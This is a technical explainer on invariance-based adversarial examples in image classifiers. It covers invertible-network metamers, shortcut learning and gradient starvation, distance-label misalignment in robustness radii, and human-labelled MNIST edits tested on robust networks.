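1. Run A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run B through the network and keep its unused variables.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards.

The result is an image with exactly the scores of A, and finding it takes no search. A toy network with one layer shows the arithmetic. Its input is a pair of numbers (a, b), its score is a + b², and its unused variable is b:

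| | Input (a, b) | Score | Unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| B | (−3, −3) | 6 | −3 |
| Combined | (−4, −3) | 5 | −3 |

The combined input lies close to B but has the score of A.

Because the network is invertible, there is always an input with A's scores and B's unused variables. In the experiment, these combined images looked like B, both for MNIST digits and for ImageNet photographs. If the scores of a 3 captured whatever makes it a 3, combining them with the unused variables of a 7 should have given another 3, perhaps with the slant of the 7. Jacobsen and colleagues could change the class-specific content of almost any image this way, so most of what people use to recognise the object was in the variables that the classifier doesn't use.

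The fault also occurs in networks that are not invertible. For ResNet-152, a standard image classifier with 152 layers, a search using gradients found images that look like B but have approximately the same scores as A.

### Why ordinary training permits this

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the network gives the correct label a probability of p. The gradient that pushes up the correct label's score has size 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once one feature has raised p to 99%, an example therefore has a fiftieth of the influence it had at 50%, and the network learns little from it about other features.

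*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with points in a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a small network used both axes to separate them. When a slight shift of the points removed the overlap, the network used only the horizontal axis.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the effect on images by stacking an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, and a network trained on the photographs alone was 95.4% accurate. But four standard networks trained on the stacked images used only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones left the distribution of the networks' scores essentially unchanged,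 while randomly replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

Shah and colleagues also proved that this happens for a network with one hidden layer. In their task, either of two features is enough to determine the label, but the first requires one cut and the second requires two. After training, the network has almost no test error, and its weights on the second feature have barely changed from their random starting values.

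Ignoring features can also lower standard accuracy. In another task from Shah and colleagues, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while several complicated ones always did. Networks trained on all the features reached about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same kind reached 100%.

That result is hard to explain by starvation alone, because the simple feature leaves some examples misclassified and those examples still have large gradients. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give a further reason in a linear task with three kinds of feature:

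- A stable feature always equals the label, +1 or −1.
- A shortcut equals ten times the label in 90% of cases and ten times the opposite label in the rest.
- The other 298 features are random noise.

A linear model could make no mistakes using only the stable feature. When trained on 1,000 examples, it fitted all of them, but its accuracy fell below 40% on new data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

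The model relies more on the shortcut because doing so keeps its weights small. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient training on cross-entropy tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the score in favour of the correct label. The stable feature needs a weight of 1 to provide that margin, but the shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs only 0.1. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, and the model gets those right by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut has more influence than the stable feature if it is reliable enough and large enough and there are enough noise features.

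More data can help if it exposes the shortcut's mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest joint description of a model and its data. As the data grow, their theory predicts a move from simple shortcuts to complex features, but only when better predictions shorten the description of the data by more than the added complexity lengthens the description of the model. By that reasoning, no amount of data would remove a shortcut that is never wrong in training, because other features could not improve the predictions.

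### Making the unused variables useless

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the fault to what cross-entropy leaves out. Let I(y; x) be the mutual information between the label y and the image x, which measures how much the image reveals about the label. For ten equally likely digits that anyone can read, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An invertible network loses no information, so its class scores z_s and unused variables z_n together reveal exactly as much as the image does:

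$$\begin{aligned}I(y;x)=I(y;z_s,z_n)&=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)\\&=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).\end{aligned}$$

The vertical bar means "given": I(y; z_n | z_s) is what the unused variables add for someone who already knows the scores.

Minimizing cross-entropy increases only the first term, I(y; z_s). Suppose every training image contains a mark that reveals its label. The scores can then reach 3.3 bits by encoding the mark, while the digit's shape, which on its own also carries 3.3 bits about the label, stays in the unused variables. Once the scores are known, the shape adds no information about the label, so the first line of the identity holds and the loss is as low as it can be.

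Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, penalises label information in the unused variables. It adds a second classifier, q, which tries to read the label from z_n:

$$\min_\theta\max_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_\varphi(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

The invertible network has weights θ, and the second classifier has weights φ. Training φ makes the second classifier better at finding the label, while training θ makes the label harder for it to find and keeps the main classifier accurate. Because the network is invertible, it cannot delete the digit's shape, so the shape must either affect the scores or become unreadable from the unused variables alone. The method needs an invertible network because an ordinary one could satisfy the second term by discarding the shape.

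Theorem 6 of the paper states when this protects the classifier after the data change. With a prime for quantities measured on the changed data, it assumes that

- training has removed all label information from the unused variables, so I(y; z_n) = 0,
- the change does not put any back, so I′(y; z_n) ≤ I(y; z_n), and
- the scores reveal no more about the label together with the unused variables than alone, so I′(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I′(y; z_s).

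The first two assumptions give I′(y; z_n) = 0. The second line of the identity and the third assumption then yield

$$I'(y;x)=I'(y;z_s\mid z_n)\le I'(y;z_s)\le I'(y;x),$$

where the last step holds because the scores are computed from the image. The two ends are equal, so the scores contain all the label information in the changed images.

The last two assumptions exclude a loophole. Suppose the marks are numbered from 0 to 9, the scores encode only the mark, and one unused variable stores the digit minus the mark's number, modulo 10. In training this difference is always 0, so it carries no information about the digit and the second classifier fails. If someone removes the marks and the network treats a missing mark as 0, the unused variable equals the digit, which violates the second assumption. If someone shuffles the marks instead, neither the scores nor the unused variable reveals the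 digit alone, but together they do, which violates the third.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem concerns only information, so the scores may contain everything needed to identify a digit while the wrong digit still has the highest score.

### Digits with a giveaway pixel

To test the loss, Jacobsen and colleagues built shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST in which each training image has one added pixel whose position reveals the digit. The test images omit this shortcut, leaving only the handwritten digit, which people can still read.

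An ordinary ResNet and an invertible network both classified every training example correctly. Without the pixel, the ResNet mislabelled 73.80% of the digits and the invertible network 57.09%, while random guessing would mislabel 90%. Training the invertible network with independence cross-entropy lowered its error to 34.73%.

With the same architecture, the new loss therefore cut the error by 22 percentage points. The paper's figure of 38% uses the ResNet as the baseline, so it also includes the benefit of switching to an invertible network. An error of 34.73% is still very poor for MNIST, where ordinary classifiers trained without the giveaway pixel mislabel about 1% of digits or fewer.

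The second version of shiftMNIST uses background textures. In training, the texture behind a digit reveals its label, but at test time the textures are random. This change is harder to handle than a missing pixel, because a random texture usually points to a wrong digit rather than to none. Networks trained with cross-entropy again relied on the shortcut, and the new loss again reduced the error.

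### Are the constructed images too strange to matter?

The combined images are computed, and a network may never receive similar inputs in practice. If they do not resemble natural data, the pre-images of natural photographs could be harmless in practical use.

Some evidence supports this objection. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator to rebuild ImageNet pictures from only a classifier's scores. For an ordinary ResNet-152, the rebuilt pictures kept much of the originals' colour, texture and background but lost details such as exact positions and whether the scene faced left or right. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) had found that even the ten scores of an MNIST classifier retain much of the information about the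 input.

These results are compatible with the combined images. The generator learned to produce natural-looking pictures, so from all the images with roughly the right scores it picks a plausible one, which tends to resemble the original. Running an invertible network backwards picks an image from the same set that resembles something else. The rebuilt pictures are also imperfect evidence about pre-images, because many of them do not produce the original image's scores. When Teterwak and colleagues passed rebuilt versions of correctly classified images back through the ordinary ResNet-152, only 49.3% got their original label.

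A pre-image thus appears to contain different kinds of images depending on how one searches it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images matched to the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable, while *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that a gradient-free search finds much more interpretable ones for ordinary networks.

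A search that starts from random noise mostly finds images that still look like noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted noise images until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, they varied in over 130,000 of 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs.

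Part of this gap comes from the method, because random noise already varies about equally in every direction and a small adjustment leaves most of that variation in place. The measurement still shows that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently labels "cat". But people would give most of these images no label, so they do not count as invariance-based adversarial examples.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found far more natural-looking images, and they did it with ordinary networks. Their method starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves it step by step towards a target, such as a terrier. At each step it

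1. computes the direction from the current image to the target,
2. removes the part of that direction that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and
3. adds a small correction that pushes the confidence back up.

They tried this on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each, using ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small transformer:

| Network | Mean confidence in the source class, original photograph | Mean confidence on the straight line to the final image | Mean largest pixel difference between final image and target |
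|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.046 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.116 |

The final images are almost indistinguishable from the targets, yet the network still classifies them as the source. This answers the worry about invertible networks but makes the result harder to interpret, because an image within 0.046 of a real terrier that a network classifies as a goose is also a sensitivity-based adversarial example of the terrier. The network has failed to respond to a huge change from the goose, but it has also responded to a tiny change from the terrier. Both descriptions fit any combined image very close to B.

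With the images that Balasubramanian and colleagues found, ResNet-50 keeps its answer along the whole straight line between the images, as one animal gradually changes into the other. An ordinary attack typically doesn't produce this result. If an attacker alters a terrier slightly until the network classifies it as a goose, the network's confidence in "goose" usually drops to near zero partway between the altered terrier and a real goose.

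The stacked images of Shah and colleagues avoid both problems. Their halves are unaltered dataset images, and replacing a whole photograph of a car with one of a truck is a large perturbation. But a 0 stacked on a truck has no agreed true label, so ignoring the photograph is not clearly a mistake. On shiftMNIST the true label is clear, because people would read the handwriting regardless of the extra pixel or the background. Together the two experiments are better evidence than the combined images that ordinary training leaves networks insensitive to features that matter.

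### Remedies for ordinary networks

Two later methods reduce reliance on shortcuts without an invertible network. Ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as an example's margin grows, so training can keep lowering it by making the network more confident on examples where the shortcut works. Puli and colleagues proposed margin control, which uses losses that reach a minimum at a chosen margin and then rise, pushing all examples towards the same margin. They proved that in their linear task, with fewer features than training examples, a model with equal margins on every example uses only the stable feature. On image and text tasks with unlabelled shortcuts, margin control always did better than ordinary training.

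An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each label is given the image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) instead uses a generative classifier, which estimates how probable the image is given each label and picks the label that makes the image most probable. For images, the method adds noise, has an image generator try to remove it once for each label, and picks the label with the smallest error. A generator that has learned only the shortcut models the rest of the image badly, so its training continues to reward learning the other features.

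They compared the two approaches on five datasets with known shortcuts or shifts. In Waterbirds, for instance, the background usually indicates whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The second number in each pair is accuracy on the worst-affected group or on data from a new source:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, standard / shifted | Generative classifier, standard / shifted |
|---|---|---|
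| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on shifted data every time. Its standard accuracy was also higher on three datasets, but almost 11 points lower on CivilComments. When both approaches used the same architecture on CivilComments, the generative objective raised accuracy on the worst group from 35.7% to 61.4%, so the benefit there comes from the objective and not from a larger network.

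The method works best when the stable feature varies little. In a simple simulation, Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after only 16 training examples. When they made the stable feature four times as variable, however, it did worse than an ordinary classifier on both familiar and shifted data. Classifying a picture also takes many passes through the generator for every possible label, and they call this much computation impractical. They did not search for images with identical scores, so it remains unknown whether generative classifiers have less harmful pre-images or only rely less on the shortcuts in these datasets.

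## Why does enforcing robustness make a network ignore changes that matter?

Ordinary training allows a network to ignore features that determine the true label. Enforcing robustness can require the network to ignore them, because its prediction must stay the same under every change within the perturbation radius, including any change that turns one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius avoids the problem under the usual norms, because a small radius leaves out many harmless changes and a large one includes some that matter.

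### The nearest image with another label

For an input x with true label y, they write ε\*(x) for the length of the shortest change that produces an image with another label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\ne y\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\ne\bot.$$

The changed image must have a different label, so turning a 3 into a meaningless scribble, which has no label, doesn't count. If changing twenty pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and changing fewer can't produce another digit, then ε\*(x) = 20 in the ℓ0 norm.

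Harmless changes can be much larger. Suppose the same 3 fades a little, so that its black pixels go from 0 to 0.2 and its white pixels from 1 to 0.8. Anyone would still read a 3, but all 784 pixels have changed, so the faded 3 is much farther from the original than the 5 is in the ℓ0 norm. It is also farther in the ℓ2 norm, at 5.6 against about 4.5. The ℓ∞ norm ranks these two changes correctly, at 0.2 against 1, but it misranks others. Sliding the 3 sideways by two pixels is a change of size 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, whereas people read a different digit after some changes of only 0.4.

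These are cases of distance-label misalignment. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for all inputs x, x₁ and x₂,

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{O}(x_2)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)\;\implies\;\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2).$$

For the distance to be aligned, every input with the same true label as x must be closer to x than any input with a different true label.

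The effect of the requirement depends on the ℓ0 radius chosen around the 3. With a radius of 19, the ball excludes both the 5 and the faded 3, so a network can satisfy the requirement and still classify the faded 3 as an 8. With a radius of 25, the ball contains the 5, so a network that labels the original correctly and satisfies the requirement must also label the 5 as a 3. This makes the 5 an invariance-based adversarial example. Covering the faded 3 would take a radius of 784, but that ball contains every possible image, so only a constant classifier could satisfy the requirement.

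Enforcing robustness within too large a radius forces the network to make errors, whereas good training may still avoid the errors that too small a radius allows.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study linear classifiers, for which all of this can be calculated. Suppose the true label is the sign of x₁, a model answers with the sign of 4x₁ + 3x₂, and the input is (2, 0). The true label changes once x₁ falls by more than 2, so ε\*(x) = 2 in the ℓ2 norm. Changing x₂ never affects the true label, but lowering it by 2.7 takes the model's score from 8 to −0.1 and flips its answer. A robustness radius of 1.9 is too small to cover that harmless change. A radius of 2.7 covers it, but also covers the point (−0.5, 0), where the true label is −1 and robustness would require the model to answer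 +1.

They call a change consistent if it leaves the true score, here x₁, exactly as it was. A consistent change of ℓ2 length ε can flip the model's answer if and only if

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|\ge|\hat w\cdot x|,$$

where ŵ is the list of the model's weights and ŵ⊥ is the part of it at right angles to the true weights. In the example this means 3ε ≥ 8. A model with the true weights has ŵ⊥ = 0, so no consistent change can fool it at any radius. Even so, its ordinary robust error is above zero whenever some inputs lie within ε of the true boundary. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore propose an error that counts only consistent changes. Like the definition by Suggala and colleagues, it stops penalising correct changes of answer but can't detect excessive invariance.

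### Why nobody has a perfect distance

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, but constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that gives every input its true label. Tramèr and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 4 by showing how to construct each from the other.

With an aligned distance, ten labelled images, one of each digit, would be enough to classify any drawn digit correctly without training. Each new image would get the label of the closest of the ten. If the new image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the example of a 3 is the closest, because it is the only one with the same label.

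Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. This distance is aligned because the classifier is always right, so inputs that share a true label are closer together than inputs that don't.

Under this distance, the ball of radius 1/2 around an image of a 3 contains every possible 3 and nothing else. A network that labelled one image of each digit correctly, and gave the same label to everything in the ball around that image, would classify every digit correctly. Local robustness would then fully specify the task, but writing down that specification would require having already solved the task.

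### What the lemma leaves open

Alignment is such a strict condition that a distance can fail it and still be useful. Suppose the input is a single number and the true label is its sign. The ordinary distance between numbers is misaligned with even this task, because 0.1 is closer to −0.1 than to 5. But it is still useful here, since a classifier can safely keep its label for the input 5 under any change smaller than 5. Norms fail in the same way on almost any task with inputs near a boundary between classes. The lemma rules out a distance that works everywhere, but an imperfect one may still work well around most of the inputs we care about.

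The lemma also doesn't rule out a safe radius for a given input x. Any radius below ε\*(x) is safe in that it never requires a wrong answer near x. But ε\*(x) varies between inputs, while a robustness requirement normally uses one radius for the whole dataset. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

Chowdhury and Urner's *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) illustrates the problem with four points in a plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) have different labels and are 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) also have different labels but are 1.1 apart. A robustness radius shared by all four points can be at most about 0.1, although the points on the right could have one of about 0.55. Chowdhury and Urner argue from such examples that the radius should adapt to the data.

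*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* calls a single radius "artificial" and instead gives each input x its own region, which contains every point closer to x than to any input of the other class. A classifier that gives each point the Bayes classifier's label for the nearest input that can occur in the data is constant on each of these regions and as accurate as the Bayes classifier. No equally accurate classifier can be constant on larger regions around every input. These results hold for an ordinary, misaligned distance.

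However, the regions depend on which inputs occur in the data, not on the true labels between those inputs. Suppose the data contain only the number 0, with label −1, and the number 1, with label +1, while the true label switches at 0.3. The region around 0 extends to 0.5, so the classifier is wrong between 0.3 and 0.5. Nobody could discover this error from the data, because they contain no inputs in that range.

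### Why a test set may not show the error

The same can happen with images. A radius that is too large makes a network wrong about certain altered digits, but this doesn't lower standard accuracy if the test set has no such digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. Yang and colleagues measured a class separation of 0.737, so a network could also fit every training image with a radius above 0.3. The error doesn't lower robust accuracy either, since that measure counts the original label as correct.

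A network also has to label new images correctly, which requires features that still predict the label after changes larger than ε\*(x). Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which in MNIST is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. But this number doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8, since people can write a thin 8 or a thick 1.

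They built a small task around such a feature. The true label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₁ is always half the true label, so it equals +0.5 or −0.5. If a change moves x₁ past zero, the true label changes with it. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the true label with probability

$$\frac{1+1/k}{2}.$$

In the world at large k is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. People who assemble a dataset tend to discard unusual inputs, which Tramèr and colleagues represent by lowering k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time. Leaving aside a small rate of labelling mistakes that they also include, two simple classifiers compare as follows:

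| Measure (ℓ∞ changes) | Sign of x₁ | Sign of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy on the dataset | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Share of inputs with the true label right after every change up to 0.99 | 100% | 0% |
| Standard accuracy in the world at large | 100% | 50.5% |

An input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 has the true label +1. Lowering x₁ by 0.6 makes it −0.1 and changes the true label to −1, but the classifier that uses x₂ still outputs +1. No change of 0.99 can flip the sign of x₂, so this classifier has excellent robust accuracy, while the perfect classifier has the worst possible. Training for robustness at a radius of 0.99 therefore teaches the network to use x₂. Training at a radius of 0.4 teaches it to use x₁, so the harm comes from setting the radius above 0.5.

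Switching to x₂ lowers standard accuracy on the dataset by only 4.5 points. A researcher could easily mistake this for the drop in accuracy that usually comes with robustness.

The task also has many weak features, but they can't make a classifier more accurate than one that uses only the sign of x₁, because the labelling mistakes are independent of the other features. That classifier withstands any change below 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues use the weak features to argue that the most accurate classifier on the dataset is vulnerable to tiny changes, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. The result about x₂ is unaffected.

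Networks certified at a radius of 0.4 for most MNIST test images are evidence that MNIST has overly robust features, which a constructed task can't show. These networks must be using features that still work after changes of up to 0.4, and people read some of the images within that radius as other digits.

### How the norm affects the choice of features

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analysed a similar effect in linear regression. In their model, core features determine the target, while spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the prediction by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, and an ℓ∞ attack can shift it by ε times the sum of their absolute values.

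Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value. The weights in the first two rows below then give almost the same predictions. So do those in the third if the spurious feature is twice as large:

| Weights (core, spurious) | Largest shift, ℓ2 attack | Largest shift, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| (½, ½) | 0.71ε | ε |
| (0, ½), spurious feature twice as large | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |

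Using both features helps against an ℓ2 attacker, who has to divide a fixed budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both by the full radius, so the spurious feature helps only if its scale is larger. In the task by Tramèr and colleagues, x₂ is twice as large as x₁, which is why a large ℓ∞ radius favours x₂.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each norm. They pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy dropped when the backgrounds were random rather than from the object's class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For one ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

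In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour was a clue to the class. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the clue, as long as the test images had the same tints. A misleading feature can thus improve a network's robustness score. However, these experiments did not directly test whether networks miss changes that alter an image's label, which is a slightly different failure from relying on backgrounds or tints.

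### A classifier that turns pixels black or white

A classifier described by Jacobsen and colleagues shows which changes a robust model can miss. It turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a neural network. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this step hardly affects standard accuracy. It also makes the classifier very robust in the ℓ∞ norm, because a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.45 turns black again.

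The same step also erases meaningful edits. Suppose someone turns a 1 into a 4 by drawing the missing strokes in grey, at a brightness of 0.45. People see a 4, but after the first step the image is identical to the original 1. The neural network therefore receives the same input for both images, and training cannot make it classify them differently.

Defences in use at the time may have been little better. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) reported that the leading ℓ∞ defence for MNIST performed "not much better than simple input binarization". The defence was also highly vulnerable to ℓ0 and ℓ2 changes and confidently assigned digits to unrecognisable images. A threshold would have been enough to achieve similar scores, although this doesn't prove that the network had learned one.

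### A classifier that ignores ten coordinates

Invariance can also go unnoticed in a classifier that was not trained to be robust. For example, a classifier by Jacobsen and colleagues tells two concentric spheres apart while ignoring 10 of the 500 coordinates. It measures the length of the vector formed by the other 490 and labels a point "outer" if that length exceeds a threshold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task, with spheres of radius 1 and 1.3.

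On a random point the ignored coordinates account for only about 2% of the squared length. The measured length is therefore about 0.99 on the inner sphere and 1.29 on the outer one, and a threshold of, say, 1.13 classifies practically every random point correctly. An attacker can do the following to typical points:

| Point | Measured length | Ignored length | Total length | True label | Answer |
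|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner, original | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1 | inner | inner |
| Inner, after an invariance attack | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.3 | outer | inner |
| Outer, original | 1.29 | 0.18 | 1.3 | outer | outer |
| Outer, after a sensitivity attack | 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.3 | outer | inner |

The invariance attack leaves the measured coordinates unchanged and stretches the ignored ones until the point reaches the outer sphere. It can't work in reverse because any point on the inner sphere has a measured length of at most 1, so the answer correctly changes to "inner". The sensitivity attack shrinks the measured coordinates and stretches the ignored ones to keep the total length at 1.3. It fails on the inner sphere because the measured length there cannot reach the threshold.

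Both attacks end at the same kind of point, one on the outer sphere with large values in the coordinates the network ignores. They differ only in where they start. A researcher who used only sensitivity attacks on data mostly from the inner sphere would find almost nothing wrong.

Networks that learn this task from examples can have similar faults. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers that made no errors on 20 million random test points. When they searched along the inner sphere, they still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

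They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It is right everywhere only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If some αᵢ is above 1, moving along the inner sphere towards that axis eventually changes the answer, which is a sensitivity failure. If some αᵢ is below 0.59, a point on that axis can move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the answer, which is an invariance failure.

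After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. It still made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at roughly 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a small coordinate along every axis, so the coefficients that are too large offset the ones that are too small in the sum.

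## What happened when robust digit classifiers were tested against human judgement?

Tramèr and colleagues edited MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, then checked whether neural networks changed their answers too. Robust networks usually kept the original label, and did so more often than an ordinary network. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one of the robust networks would keep the original label on most test images.

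MNIST was a natural choice for this test because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained networks to withstand large changes, and many of them considered robust digit recognition close to solved.

### Turning one digit into another

Human labels are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of edited images without using any network, then tested all the networks on it. For each of 100 random test images, a program looked for the closest image of a different digit. It searched the training images and copies of them rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These transformations rarely change which digit a person sees.

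For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the program then discarded the changes it did not need. Suppose the original is an 8 and the closest match is a 3:

1. Mark every pixel that differs by more than 0.5 between the two images.
2. Group the marked pixels into clusters, three in this case.
3. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, which gives eight candidates.
4. Use an image generator trained on digits to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a 3, and choose on that basis.

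In this example only one of the three clusters mattered. The clean-up halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful edits changed about 26 of the 784.

The ℓ∞ edits are simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The program moved every pixel towards the target image by at most ε. With ε = 0.4, a black pixel that is white in the target rises to 0.4, and a white pixel that is black in the target falls to 0.6. The program also used target digits that tend to give convincing results, so a 1 always became a 4 or a 7.

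One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered digits and half randomly selected edits. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. Everyone agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

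| Type of edit | Share that changed people's label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, handmade | 88% |

At ε = 0.3, even a person trying to change the label failed on about three images in four. At ε = 0.4, handmade edits nearly always worked. Contrast probably explains the difference. With ε = 0.3, new strokes reach a brightness of at most 0.3 while the old ones fade only to 0.7, so the original digit still stands out. With ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, which are similar greys. For most MNIST digits, the smallest label-changing perturbation therefore seems to lie between 0.3 and 0.4. The automated edits did much worse than the handmade ones at 0.4 because the search was weak, so their low success rate doesn't show that the radius is safe.

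The ℓ0 counts that Tramèr and colleagues report add up to 107 images instead of 100. People agreed on a new label for 55, agreed on the original label for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. In the 2019 workshop version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. They also count only 14 successful ℓ∞ edits at 0.3 under the 70% rule, although their table gives 21%. The most likely explanation is that the tables count every edit whose most common label was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it. Under the 70% rule, the success rates would be 48% for ℓ0 and 14% for ℓ∞.

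### How often networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the successful edits and counted an answer as correct if it matched the new human label. All six had matched the human labels on 99% of the unaltered digits.

| Classifier | ℓ0 edits | ℓ∞ edits, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞ edits, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
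| Adversarially trained, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

An asterisk marks changes outside the range that the defence is designed to resist, so those results don't count as breaking it. ABS (analysis by synthesis) is a generative classifier by Schott and colleagues that learns a separate model of each digit's images. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. ℓ0 Sparse is designed to resist changes to a small number of pixels.

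Every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did on all three sets of edits. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.4 by the usual measure, which counts the original labels as correct, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the successful edits of that size.

Oddly, most of the classifiers did better on the larger ℓ∞ edits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a smaller edit is less likely to alter a network's answer, so a smaller edit that still changes people's label is a stronger attack.

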